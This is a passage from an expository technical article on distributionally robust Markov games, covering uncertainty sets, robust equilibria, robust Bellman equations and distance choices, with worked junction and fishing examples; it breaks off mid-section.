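# Uncertainty sets in distributionally robust Markov games

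## Markov games and the gap between simulation and deployment

A distributionally robust Markov game models several decision-makers, or agents, who act in a shared environment whose dynamics they know only approximately. Each agent judges a plan for the whole group by the return it would receive in the worst environment from a specified collection, called the uncertainty set. This set usually contains environments close to a simulator in which the agents learned to act. The model belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how several agents learn from rewards while affecting one another's results. It takes its solution concept from game theory and its treatment of error from robust optimisation.

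The definition does not specify which environments belong in the collection. That choice affects which plans count as stable, how cautious the agents become, and how much data they need in order to learn.

### The Markov game

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard finite-horizon game with $n$ agents, $S$ states and $H$ stages. At every stage, all agents observe the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions, which form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions available and receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The next state follows the distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The distribution for a single stage, state and joint action is called a row, and all the rows together form the transition kernel $P$.

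A policy $\pi_i$ assigns to each stage and state a probability distribution over agent $i$'s own actions, and a joint policy $\pi$ does the same for joint actions. In a product policy the agents randomise independently. In a correlated policy they may coordinate through a common signal, as drivers do through a traffic light. Agent $i$'s value is the total reward it can expect from stage $h$ onward:

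$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,P}(s)=\sum_{t=h}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[r_{i,t}(s_t,a_t)\,\big|\,s_h=s\big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that arise when the agents follow $\pi$ and the transitions follow $P$.

A best response of agent $i$ is a policy that maximises its value while the other agents' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every agent plays a best response, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the joint policy may correlate the agents' actions through a common signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow a policy of its own. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE. The correlated equilibrium lies between the two, requiring that no agent gain even if it sees its recommended action before deciding whether to depart from it.

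Take two vehicles that reach an unmarked junction at the same time. Each can go or wait, and the game lasts two stages. In the first stage a vehicle that goes earns 0.3 for the time it saves, and a vehicle that waits earns nothing. The junction then ends up either clear, which is worth 1 to each vehicle in the second stage, or blocked, which is worth 0. In the simulator, a blockage follows with probability 0.8 if both vehicles go, 0.25 if exactly one goes, and 0 if both wait. A vehicle that goes alone therefore expects 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05, while the one that lets it pass expects 0.75. The expected returns, with vehicle 1's first in each cell, are:

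| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 goes | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.05, 0.75 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 0.75, 1.05 | 1.00, 1.00 |

One vehicle going while the other waits is a Nash equilibrium. The vehicle that goes would drop from 1.05 to 1 by waiting, and the other would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 by going. There is also an equilibrium in which each goes with probability 1/6. A traffic light that lets one vehicle go, with each equally likely to be chosen, produces a CCE. Each vehicle then averages 0.90, whereas a vehicle that ignored the light would average 0.875 by always waiting and 0.775 by always going.

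### Where the simulator goes wrong

The 0.25 in this example comes from a simulator, and a real junction will have a different value because tyres grip less on a wet road, sensors report late and drivers hesitate. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists subtle physical effects, sensor noise and hidden environmental factors among the things simulators omit. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) adds unexpected disturbances, deliberate attacks and the variability of human behaviour. The resulting loss of performance is usually called the sim-to-real gap. Reports of this gap in autonomous-car racing motivated *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which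 studies the multi-agent version of the problem.

Small errors accumulate over a long horizon even for a single agent. Suppose a simulator omits a 1 per cent chance, at each transition, of a permanent breakdown after which the agent earns nothing. Over 100 stages, a policy that earns 1 per stage in simulation returns 100 in simulation and about 63 on average in reality.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, which equals the probability mass one must move to turn one into the other. If every real row lies within distance $\delta$ of the simulator's row, then the value of a fixed joint policy changes by at most $\delta H(H-1)/2$, regardless of the number of agents. This is because the error at stage $h$ shifts the expected continuation value by at most $\delta$ times the range of that value, which is at most $H-h$, and adding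 up these shifts over the stages gives the bound.

With several agents, the policy they settle on may also change. Let $p$ be the real probability of a blockage when exactly one vehicle goes. Going alone is worth $1.3 - p$, and joining the other vehicle in waiting is worth 1, so the equilibria change at $p = 0.3$. At $p = 0.29$, it is still an equilibrium for one vehicle to go while the other waits, with returns of 1.01 and 0.71. At $p = 0.31$, waiting is better whatever the other vehicle does, so both wait and each gets 1. Raising $p$ by 0.02 therefore raises the waiting vehicle's return by 0.29. A single agent's optimal return cannot jump in this way, because it is the maximum over policies of returns that vary continuously with the kernel, and that maximum is also continuous.

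Farhat and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a disturbance makes one agent deviate from its expected behaviour, this changes the environment its peers face, and their adaptation affects the first agent in turn. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) gives the same motivation. The argument for the loop is qualitative, and it requires agents to keep adapting after the disturbance. Equilibria can move without this assumption, even in simple games.

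### An illegal-fishing game

Shi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game between a fisher and a police officer. The state is the number of times the fisher has been punished, from 0 to 100, and at 100 the fisher loses the licence. In each round, the fisher chooses legal or illegal fishing and the officer chooses whether to patrol. Only illegal fishing can bring a punishment, which it does with probability $p$ whether or not the officer patrols.

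Legal fishing costs the fisher 1 per round. Illegal fishing costs 20 when a punishment follows and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs $20p$. The officer earns 1 for staying in when the fishing is legal and 0 for a wasted patrol. Against illegal fishing the officer earns 1 without a patrol; with a patrol, 1 if a punishment follows and 3 if it does not, which averages $3-2p$. The expected rewards per round, the fisher's first, are:

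| | No patrol | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fishing | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Illegal fishing | −20p, 1 | −20p, 3 − 2p |

These numbers fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but shifting and rescaling an agent's rewards doesn't change its preferences. The expected rewards are the same at every punishment count, including 100, so the players face the same table in every round, and solving one round is enough to solve the game.

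The fisher compares −1 with $-20p$, whatever the officer does. Illegal fishing is better when $p < 0.05$ and worse when $p > 0.05$. The officer's best reply is to patrol if the fisher fishes illegally and to stay in otherwise.

Suppose $p = 0.049$ in city A and $p = 0.051$ in city B. In city A, the only equilibrium is illegal fishing with patrols in every round. The fisher is punished about once every 20 rounds on average and, if the horizon is long enough, loses the licence after roughly 2,040 rounds. In city B, the only equilibrium is legal fishing without patrols, and the punishment count stays at zero.

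The payoffs are more lopsided than the outcomes. The fisher gets −0.98 per round in city A and −1 in city B, a difference of 0.02, while the officer gets 2.902 in city A and 1 in city B. An agent close to indifference switches its behavior over a small difference in its own payoff, and the other agent's payoff changes much more.

The large change in payoffs is between the equilibrium the players would learn in city A and the one they would learn in city B. If both players carry city A's equilibrium into city B unchanged, the fisher gets −1.02 and the officer 2.898, almost what they had before. The game therefore doesn't quite illustrate what Shi and colleagues use it to show, that payoffs can collapse when the deployed environment deviates slightly from the simulated one.

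Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) prove a theorem that supports this milder reading in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*. They study infinite games in which a reward $t$ stages ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, and returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do. If the model has the right rewards and each of its rows lies within total variation distance $\delta$ of the true one, then an equilibrium of the model is an approximate equilibrium of the true game, in which no agent can gain more than $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 0.2 when $\delta = 0.001$, but it exceeds 1 and is uninformative when $\delta = 0.01$.

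The theorem does not guarantee that the model's equilibrium is close to any equilibrium of the true game. Subramanian and colleagues also do not know whether, in general, its value is close to that of a true equilibrium. They prove that no agent falls far short of its equilibrium value, but only for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the fishing game, the values can be far apart. The fisher in city B would gain just 0.02 per round by abandoning city A's equilibrium, yet the officer earns 1.9 more per round under that equilibrium than under city B's only equilibrium.

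### The worst-case value

A robust Markov game replaces the single kernel with a set of kernels for each agent. The simulator supplies the nominal kernel $P^0$, and agent $i$ treats every kernel in its uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ as possible at deployment. The set is centred on $P^0$, and its radius $\sigma_i$ limits how far a distribution may depart from the centre. The agent then scores a joint policy by its lowest value over the set:

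$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}_i} V_{i,h}^{\pi,P}(s).$$

As Farhat and colleagues point out, the worst-case value is a lower bound on real performance if the real environment lies in the set. The bound assumes that the other agents keep to $\pi$, and it does not apply to environments outside the set.

In the robust version of the fishing game, each player allows $p$ to lie anywhere within 0.005 of its nominal value. The fisher in city A plans for the worst case, $p = 0.054$, where illegal fishing costs 1.08 per round, and so fishes legally. In city B the worst case is $p = 0.056$ and the cost is 1.12, so the fisher there also fishes legally. Both cities now have the same equilibrium, legal fishing without patrols.

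If city A's nominal value is exactly right, robustness lowers the fisher's payoff by 0.02 per round and the officer's by 1.902. Robustness also moves the switching point but doesn't remove it. The robust fisher changes behaviour when the nominal $p$ plus 0.005 equals 0.05, which is at a nominal $p$ of 0.045. Two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would again end up with opposite equilibria.

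Shi and colleagues note that the example's uncertainty set is outside the class their theorems cover. A single parameter governs both the punishments and the rewards. The players' expected future payoff is the same at every punishment count, so changing the transitions alone would not lower their payoffs, and the whole effect comes through the rewards.

### Robust equilibria

Equilibrium carries over once each agent compares worst-case values. A product policy $\pi$ is a robust Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every initial state $s$,

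$$V_{i,1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_{i,1}^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i},\,\sigma_i}(s),$$

so that no agent can raise its own worst-case return by deviating alone. A robust CCE is a possibly correlated joint policy whose worst-case value for each agent is at least as large as the right-hand side. No agent gains, in worst-case return, by ignoring the plan altogether. Algorithms look for approximate versions, in which the gain from deviating is at most some small $\varepsilon$.

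Zhang and colleagues treat the uncertainty as an extra player, nature, who plays against each agent. Each agent in effect has its own adversary, so a robust game with $n$ agents resembles an ordinary game with $2n$ players. The adversaries can choose different environments. One agent may plan for a slippery road while another plans for a slow one, and the equilibrium reflects both worst cases even if no single road is both slippery and slow. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues observe, a two-player game that is zero-sum in the simulator generally stops being zero-sum once both players plan for their own worst cases.

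Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists when states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that computing one is PPAD-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely, even for two-player zero-sum games where only the rewards are uncertain. But a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a one-stage game can be computed with a linear program, which is why much of the work on learning in robust Markov games aims at robust CCE.

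### Origins of the model

Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 as stochastic games, and Littman proposed them in 1994 as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Robustness came from single-agent research. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, studied robust Markov decision processes, which have one agent and an uncertainty set. They showed that backward induction still works if the set is a product of separate pieces, one for each state and action. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006) applied worst-case reasoning to one-shot games with uncertain payoffs. Kardeş and co-authors (2011) studied robust stochastic games, which add uncertainty to games with many stages, and proved that equilibria exist. Wang treats their work as the complement of Aghassi and Bertsimas's. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues brought the model to multi-agent reinforcement learning, with algorithms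 that learn the equilibrium. Their definition allows both rewards and transitions to vary, but they develop their algorithms for uncertain rewards with known transitions. Later work on sample requirements, including that of Shi, Wang and Farhat, mostly studies uncertain transitions with known rewards.

### Four choices that fix an uncertainty set

None of these definitions determines $\mathcal{U}_i$. Shi, Gai and colleagues call formulating it an open challenge for the field. Building an uncertainty set requires four decisions.

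An uncertainty set has a centre, normally the simulator's rows or some average of them. A distance and a radius together determine how far the real distribution may lie from the centre and in which directions. Sets also differ in how they are divided. The standard set has a separate ball for every state and joint action, so the worst case in one row does not restrict the worst case in another, while other sets constrain the rows jointly. The set may also depend on the joint policy. Shi, Gai and colleagues let each agent's set depend on how the other agents are expected to play.

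The exact definition of a total variation ball can decide the equilibrium. Suppose both vehicles at the junction have a ball of radius 0.1 around each row. Wang's version allows any next state, including those to which the simulator gives probability zero. The worst case then adds 0.1 to the chance of a blockage in all four cells of the table, so every return falls by 0.1 and the equilibria don't change. Ghosh and colleagues allow only next states that the simulator can produce, because agents who learn by acting in the nominal environment never observe the others. A blockage then remains impossible when both vehicles wait, so waiting together keeps its return of 1, while the return from going alone falls to 0.95. The only robust equilibrium is for both vehicles to wait.

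Suppose the real probability of a blockage when one vehicle goes is 0.31, which lies inside both sets. With Wang's ball, the vehicles may still settle on one going and one waiting. The vehicle that goes receives 0.99, which is above its guaranteed minimum of 0.95, but it would have received 1 by waiting. A robust equilibrium guarantees each agent a minimum return across the set, but it may not be an equilibrium of the environment the agents actually face.

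## One ball for each state and joint action

Most papers on robust Markov games build the uncertainty set in the same way, with a separate ball around every row of the simulator. Shi and colleagues define the set of agent $i$ as

$$\mathcal{U}_i = \bigotimes_{h,s,a}\,\mathcal{U}_{i,h}(s,a), \qquad \mathcal{U}_{i,h}(s,a)=\left\{q\in\Delta(\mathcal{S}) : \rho\big(q,P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\sigma_i\right\}.$$

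Here $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ contains all distributions over states, and $\rho$ measures the distance between two of them, for example by total variation. The set product $\bigotimes$ means that choosing any distribution from each ball gives a kernel in $\mathcal{U}_i$. Because $a$ is the action of all agents together, this is the joint-action set. It is also described in the literature as agent-wise $(s,a)$-rectangular, where "agent-wise" means each agent may choose its own radius and even its own distance.

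At the junction, the set has one ball for each of the four cells of the table. With a radius of 0.1, it contains a kernel in which a blockage is 0.1 more likely than simulated when vehicle 1 goes alone and 0.1 less likely when vehicle 2 goes alone. A wet road would probably shift both probabilities in the same direction, but a joint-action set lets them vary independently. The number of balls also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, so each agent has that many balls at every stage and state.

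### The robust Bellman equation

For one fixed kernel $P$, the ordinary Bellman equation computes an agent's value by working backward from the last stage:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\left[r_{i,h}(s,a)+P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,P}\right].$$

The product of the row and the value vector is the expected continuation value. The robust value is harder to compute because it is a minimum over whole kernels, so that all the rows have to vary at once. The product structure reduces this to one small problem per row. That small problem is the robust backup, the lowest expected continuation value within a ball:

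$$T_{\sigma_i}(p,u)=\min_{q:\,\rho(q,p)\le\sigma_i} q\,u .$$

Start from $W_{i,H+1}=0$ and compute, stage by stage,

$$W_{i,h}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\left[r_{i,h}(s,a)+T_{\sigma_i}\big(P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,a),\,W_{i,h+1}\big)\right].$$

These numbers are the robust values. Under every kernel in the set, the agent's value is at least $W$. To see this, suppose that $V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,P}\ge W_{i,h+1}$ in every state. The row $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$ has no negative entries, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. The row also lies in its ball, so its product with $W_{i,h+1}$ is at least the robust backup. Averaging over joint actions and adding the rewards gives $V_{i,h}^{\pi,P}\ge W_{i,h}$, and the argument repeats back to the first stage.

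Some kernel in the set also gives exactly $W$. For each stage, state and joint action, choose a distribution in the ball that attains the minimum in the robust backup. One exists because the ball is closed and bounded. Then assemble all the chosen rows into one kernel. This is where the product structure enters, since it guarantees that the assembled kernel belongs to $\mathcal{U}_i$. Under this kernel every inequality in the previous paragraph becomes an equality. It follows that

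$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\left[r_{i,h}(s,a)+T_{\sigma_i}\big(P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,a),\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}\big)\right],$$

which is the robust Bellman equation.

Without the product structure, the recursion can be too pessimistic. Suppose a policy mixes two joint actions equally, and an error in either row could reduce the agent's value by 0.1. If the set allows an error in only one of the two rows, the worst kernel reduces the value by 0.05 on average, but the recursion subtracts 0.1. The recursion then gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case value, but not the value itself. Ghosh and colleagues still use the joint-action set in 2026 because it is tractable, and they note that robust problems with no rectangularity can be NP-hard even for a single agent.

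The earlier breakdown example has 100 stages and a reward of 1 per stage until the vehicle breaks down. With a total variation radius of 0.01, the worst row at every transition moves 0.01 of probability from "running" to "broken", so the recursion for the value of a running vehicle is $V_h = 1 + 0.99\,V_{h+1}$. The value at the first stage is $(1-0.99^{100})/0.01$, or about 63.4, which matches the real return. The adversary uses the full radius at all 99 transitions, because using it at one leaves the other balls unchanged. If the ball excludes next states that the simulator never produces, as Ghosh and colleagues require, the robust value stays at 100.

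A similar equation gives the best worst-case value that agent $i$ can reach while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$:

$$V_{i,h}^{\dagger}(s)=\max_{b}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(s)}\left[r_{i,h}(s,(b,a_{-i}))+T_{\sigma_i}\big(P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,(b,a_{-i})),\,V_{i,h+1}^{\dagger}\big)\right].$$

Wang proves that this remains correct when the deviating agent can use the full history of play. He builds a kernel from the rows that minimise the continuation value $V_{i,h+1}^{\dagger}$ and shows that no deviation has a value above $V_i^{\dagger}$ under it. The agent therefore could not do better even if the adversary announced this kernel before play began.

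In both equations, the minimum is inside the expectation over joint actions, so the adversary can choose a different row for each joint action that occurs, instead of one response to the agents' mixed policies. Wang shows that the values would be the same if the adversary chose each row after seeing the history and the current joint action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, connects the single-agent version of this set with perfect-information stochastic games, in which the players move in turn and see each other's moves.

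### A separate adversary for every agent

The robust game can be described as a game with $2n$ players, where each agent $i$ has an adversary that picks a kernel $P^i$ from $\mathcal{U}_i$ and receives the negative of agent $i$'s return under $P^i$. This choice does not affect the other agents' payoffs, as if each agent and its adversary had a private copy of the environment.

Wang's kernel makes the correspondence exact. At a robust Nash equilibrium, agent $i$'s policy is a best response to the kernel that caps the payoff from all its deviations, and that kernel is also the worst one for the policy. The agents' policies and these kernels therefore form an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the $2n$-player game. Conversely, the agents' policies in any Nash equilibrium of that game form a robust Nash equilibrium.

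Separate adversaries also break the zero-sum property. Suppose that in the simulator, a joint action leads to one of two states with probability 1/2 each. The continuation values in these states are 1 and 0 for agent 1, and −1 and 0 for agent 2, so the agents' expected values are 0.5 and −0.5. If both agents have a total variation radius of 0.2, agent 1's adversary moves 0.2 of probability away from the first state, which reduces agent 1's value to 0.3. Agent 2's adversary moves 0.2 towards the first state, which reduces agent 2's value to −0.7, so the robust values sum to −0.4.

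The two agents' robust values cannot have a positive sum in any zero-sum game. If $u$ is agent 1's continuation value and $-u$ is agent 2's, their sum is the lowest value of $qu$ over distributions $q$ in agent 1's ball minus the highest over those in agent 2's ball. Both balls contain the nominal row, so this difference is at most zero. It is zero only if every distribution in both balls gives the same expected value.

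The agents can now both gain from a deal. Suppose they can also take a joint action that transfers 0.4 of immediate reward from agent 2 to agent 1 and, in the simulator, leads to the state whose value is 0 for both. Agent 1's worst case is 0.4, because its continuation value is already as low as it can be. Agent 2's adversary can still move 0.2 of probability to the state where agent 2's value is −1, so agent 2's worst case is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. Both robust values are higher than under the original joint action. In the simulator, agent 1 would refuse this deal because it expects 0.5 without it, and no change can benefit both agents in a zero-sum game.

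Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, describe the same difficulty as a failure of min-max duality. In a standard two-player zero-sum game, the highest return agent 1 can guarantee equals the lowest return agent 2 can hold it to, and this equality yields an equilibrium. In the robust game, agent 1 calculates this return with the kernel that is worst for agent 1, and agent 2 calculates it with the kernel that is best for agent 1. In the example above, before the deal is available, the two values are 0.3 and 0.7, even though neither agent has a choice to make. The adversaries agree when all agents have the same rewards and the same uncertainty set, because they then minimise the same return.

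### What a robust equilibrium promises

The robust value is a guaranteed minimum on agent $i$'s average return when the real kernel lies in agent $i$'s own set and the others keep to their policies. One agent may therefore have this guarantee while another does not. If the two vehicles use radii of 0.1 and 0.02 and some real row is 0.05 away from the simulator's, only the vehicle with the larger radius has it. A single run can still return much less than the robust value.

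Any joint policy, whether or not it is an equilibrium, guarantees each agent this minimum return, which is the agent's robust value for that policy. At a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent could have secured a higher minimum by changing only its own policy.

The guarantee also covers environments that change during play or react to the agents, as long as every row stays in its ball. For finite games, this follows from Wang's result on an adversary that sees the history. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) finds something similar for infinite games among many interchangeable agents, where each agent's reward depends on the others only through the distribution of their states. In these games, a kernel that varies over time can do no more damage than the worst fixed kernel. Knowing that the real kernel will stay fixed does not help an agent raise its guaranteed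 minimum.

As in the junction example, an agent may still gain by deviating in the deployed game. For total variation balls, this gain is at most $\sigma_i H(H-1)$. The real kernel and any other kernel in the set both lie within $\sigma_i$ of the simulator's, so their rows are at most $2\sigma_i$ apart. By the earlier bound on how much values can differ between nearby kernels, the value of a joint policy differs by at most $\sigma_i H(H-1)$ between the two. A deviation's real return can therefore exceed its worst-case return by at most this amount. Its worst-case return is no higher than the equilibrium's, which is no higher than the equilibrium's real return.

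With ten stages and a radius of 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. An ordinary equilibrium of the simulator has the same bound, because a deviation's real return can exceed its simulated return by $\sigma_i H(H-1)/2$, and the equilibrium's real return can fall short of its simulated return by the same amount. By this argument, robustness raises each agent's guaranteed return but does not make the agents less likely to want to change their policies after deployment.

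A robust equilibrium also does not identify a single kernel that is worst for every agent. In the two-state example, the minimum returns of 0.3 and −0.7 are each correct, but no environment produces both, because the agents' returns sum to 0 in every environment and these minimums sum to −0.4. A fleet operator can add the vehicles' robust values to get a valid lower bound on the fleet's total return, but the bound may be very loose. A tight bound requires a single adversary that minimises the total.

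### When robust equilibria exist

In a game with finitely many stages, states and actions, backward induction proves that a robust Nash equilibrium exists. The last stage is an ordinary one-shot game for each state, and Nash's theorem says that such a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. This fixes every agent's continuation values. One stage earlier, each joint action is therefore worth a definite number to each agent,

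$$Q_{i,h}(s,a)=r_{i,h}(s,a)+T_{\sigma_i}\big(P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,a),\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}\big),$$

and the agents again face an ordinary one-shot game. Repeating the step back to the first stage gives the equilibrium. The balls only need to be closed, so that each minimum exists.

Shi and colleagues credit *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with showing that robust Nash equilibria exist for general distances. Robust correlated equilibria and robust CCEs therefore exist too, since every robust Nash equilibrium is also both of these. In *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024), McMahan, Artiglio and Xie prove existence for a wider class of sets, which can link the rows of different joint actions at the same state.

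An infinite game has no last stage to work backward from, so the proof uses a fixed point instead. It defines a map from each joint policy to the set of joint policies made up of each agent's best responses to the others. A joint policy that belongs to its own image is a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if the policies form a compact convex set, which they do when states and actions are finite, and if the map meets two conditions. First, the best responses to any joint policy must form a non-empty convex set. Second, if a sequence of joint policies converges and a sequence of best responses to them also converges, the limit of the responses must be a best response to the limit of the policies.

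The joint-action set helps because, once the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent robust decision problem. Roch and Wang construct this problem by averaging the allowed rows over the other agents' actions. The resulting uncertainty set still has a separate piece for each state and action of agent $i$, so the single-agent theory applies. With discounted rewards, the robust Bellman equation has a unique solution, and a policy is optimal from every state if it uses only actions that attain the maximum in that equation. Any mixture of such policies is also optimal, so the set of these policies is convex.

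Long-run average reward, where an agent maximises its average reward per stage over an unlimited future, is harder to handle because a small change in transition probabilities can change the average a lot. A vehicle that earns 1 per stage while it runs has a long-run average of 1 if it never breaks down, but 0 if it has any positive chance per stage of breaking down for good. Roch and Wang prove that some two-player robust games have no Nash equilibrium under this criterion in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Their counterexample has separate groups of states that the process cannot leave, so the average depends on which group it ends up in.

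Roch and Wang recover the existence of an equilibrium under either of two assumptions, both for compact and convex uncertainty sets. One is irreducibility, which means that the process can get from any state to any other under every deterministic joint policy and every kernel in the set. Under this assumption, they prove that the robust Bellman equation for average reward has a solution, which earlier work had relied on without a valid proof. The solution need not be unique, so they also need a new argument to show that the best responses form a convex set.

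The weaker assumption is that the game is weakly communicating. This means that, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy, each agent must have a policy that takes the process from any state to any other, whatever the other agents do. Solving the Bellman equation may then miss some best responses. Roch and Wang apply Kakutani's theorem to the best responses it does find, and a fixed point is still a Nash equilibrium.

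Irreducibility must hold for every kernel in the set, which limits how large the radius can be. For example, a vehicle earns 1 per stage while it runs, breaks down with probability 0.02 per stage and returns to service with probability 0.08, so it runs 80 per cent of the time. With a total variation radius of 0.01, the worst case has a breakdown probability of 0.03 and a repair probability of 0.07, so the robust average is 0.7. At a radius of 0.02, the set includes a kernel without breakdowns, so irreducibility already fails. At 0.08, it includes one without repairs, so the worst-case average is zero.

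For irreducible games, Roch and Wang also show that equilibria for rewards discounted by $\gamma^t$ can approximate average-reward equilibria. The error is of order $\varepsilon$ if $\gamma = 1-\varepsilon/D$, where $D$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another in the worst kernel, under the policy that gets there fastest. For the vehicle with a radius of 0.01, $D$ is 100, because a breakdown may have a probability of only 0.01 per stage. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 then gives $\gamma = 0.9995$.

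### Why learning aims at the robust CCE

McMahan and colleagues show that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with two stages and uncertainty only about the transitions. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Linear programming avoids this difficulty in two-player zero-sum games without uncertainty, but it relies on the zero-sum property, which no longer holds when each player has a separate adversary.

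The difficulty remains under backward induction because each step requires a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with general payoffs. In their algorithm for average reward, Roch and Wang assume a subroutine that supplies these equilibria. Because a one-shot game can have several equilibria, their convergence proof requires the subroutine to select among them in a suitable way.

A robust CCE is easier to compute because the conditions that define it at each stage are linear. Once the continuation values are fixed, every joint action is worth $Q_i(a)$ to agent $i$, and a distribution $\nu$ over joint actions is a CCE of the one-shot game if

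$$\sum_a \nu(a)\left[Q_i(b,a_{-i})-Q_i(a)\right]\le 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every own action } b.$$

A linear program can find such a distribution $\nu$. A Nash equilibrium would also require $\nu$ to be a product of independent policies, which makes the conditions nonlinear. The joint-action set also helps keep the linear program linear, because the worst case for each joint action is a fixed number and the robust value of a plan is an ordinary average of these numbers. If the set tied the rows of different joint actions together, the worst rows could change with $\nu$.

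Solving each stage and state in this way produces a robust CCE of the whole game. Suppose no agent can gain by ignoring the plan from the next stage onward. The plan's continuation values are then at least as high as those of the best deviation, so substituting them cannot lower the robust backup. The linear conditions ensure that no agent can gain by deviating at the current stage either, and the result follows by backward induction to the first stage.

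Whether the traffic light at the junction is a robust CCE depends on the ball. With a radius of 0.1, Wang's ball again lowers every entry in the table by 0.1. A vehicle that obeys the light has a robust value of 0.80, compared with 0.775 for always waiting and 0.675 for always going, so the light is still a robust CCE. With the ball of Ghosh and colleagues, the value when both vehicles wait stays at 1. Always waiting is then worth 0.825 against a vehicle that obeys the light, more than the 0.80 from obeying, so the light is no longer a robust CCE. The only remaining robust CCE has both vehicles wait.

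A linear program with one variable for each joint action soon becomes too large, but simple learning rules can also lead to a CCE. An agent's regret is how much better its best fixed action would have done than its actual play. If every agent's average regret goes to zero in repeated play, the overall distribution of play approaches the set of CCE. Wang uses this approach at every stage before the last. Each agent updates its own strategy from the payoffs it observes, and the algorithm stores the sequence of strategies instead of a table of all joint actions. The resulting plan needs a common signal at deployment because it mixes over rounds of learning and the agents' actions are generally correlated.

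## Choosing the distance and the radius

The joint-action set does not specify the shape of each ball, which determines how far an adversary can lower the expected continuation value of a single row. The robust Bellman equation repeats that reduction at every stage, so a small difference in one row can become large over a long game.

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) defines total variation, chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein balls for a single agent. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses the contamination set for Markov games.

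One row of the transition kernel is enough to compare the distances. Suppose the next state is worth 10, 15 or 20 to an agent, and the simulator gives these states probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The nominal continuation value is then 17.5. The radius is 0.2 for every distance.

### Total variation

Under a total variation radius $\sigma$, the adversary may move up to $\sigma$ of probability from any states to any others. Moving probability $m$ from a state worth $v$ to a state worth $w$ lowers the expected value by $m(v-w)$. The adversary therefore takes probability from the best next state and puts it on the worst. If that best state holds less than $\sigma$, the adversary empties it and continues with the next best.

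In the example, 0.2 of the probability moves from the state worth 20 to the state worth 10. The worst row is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the backup is 15.5.

Wang writes the same result in terms of tail probabilities. Let $u_{\min}$ be the lowest continuation value and $\mathrm{sp}(u)$ the spread between the highest and the lowest. Then

$$T_\sigma(p,u)=u_{\min}+\int_0^{\mathrm{sp}(u)}\Big(\Pr_p\big[u-u_{\min}>\tau\big]-\sigma\Big)_+d\tau ,$$

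where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Without $\sigma$, the integral is just the expected value above the minimum. The adversary lowers the probability of exceeding each threshold by $\sigma$, or to zero if it was smaller than that. In the example, the value exceeds 10 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.6, so the backup is 10 + 5(0.9 − 0.2) + 5(0.6 − 0.2) = 15.5.

Algorithms usually compute the backup from its dual, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number:

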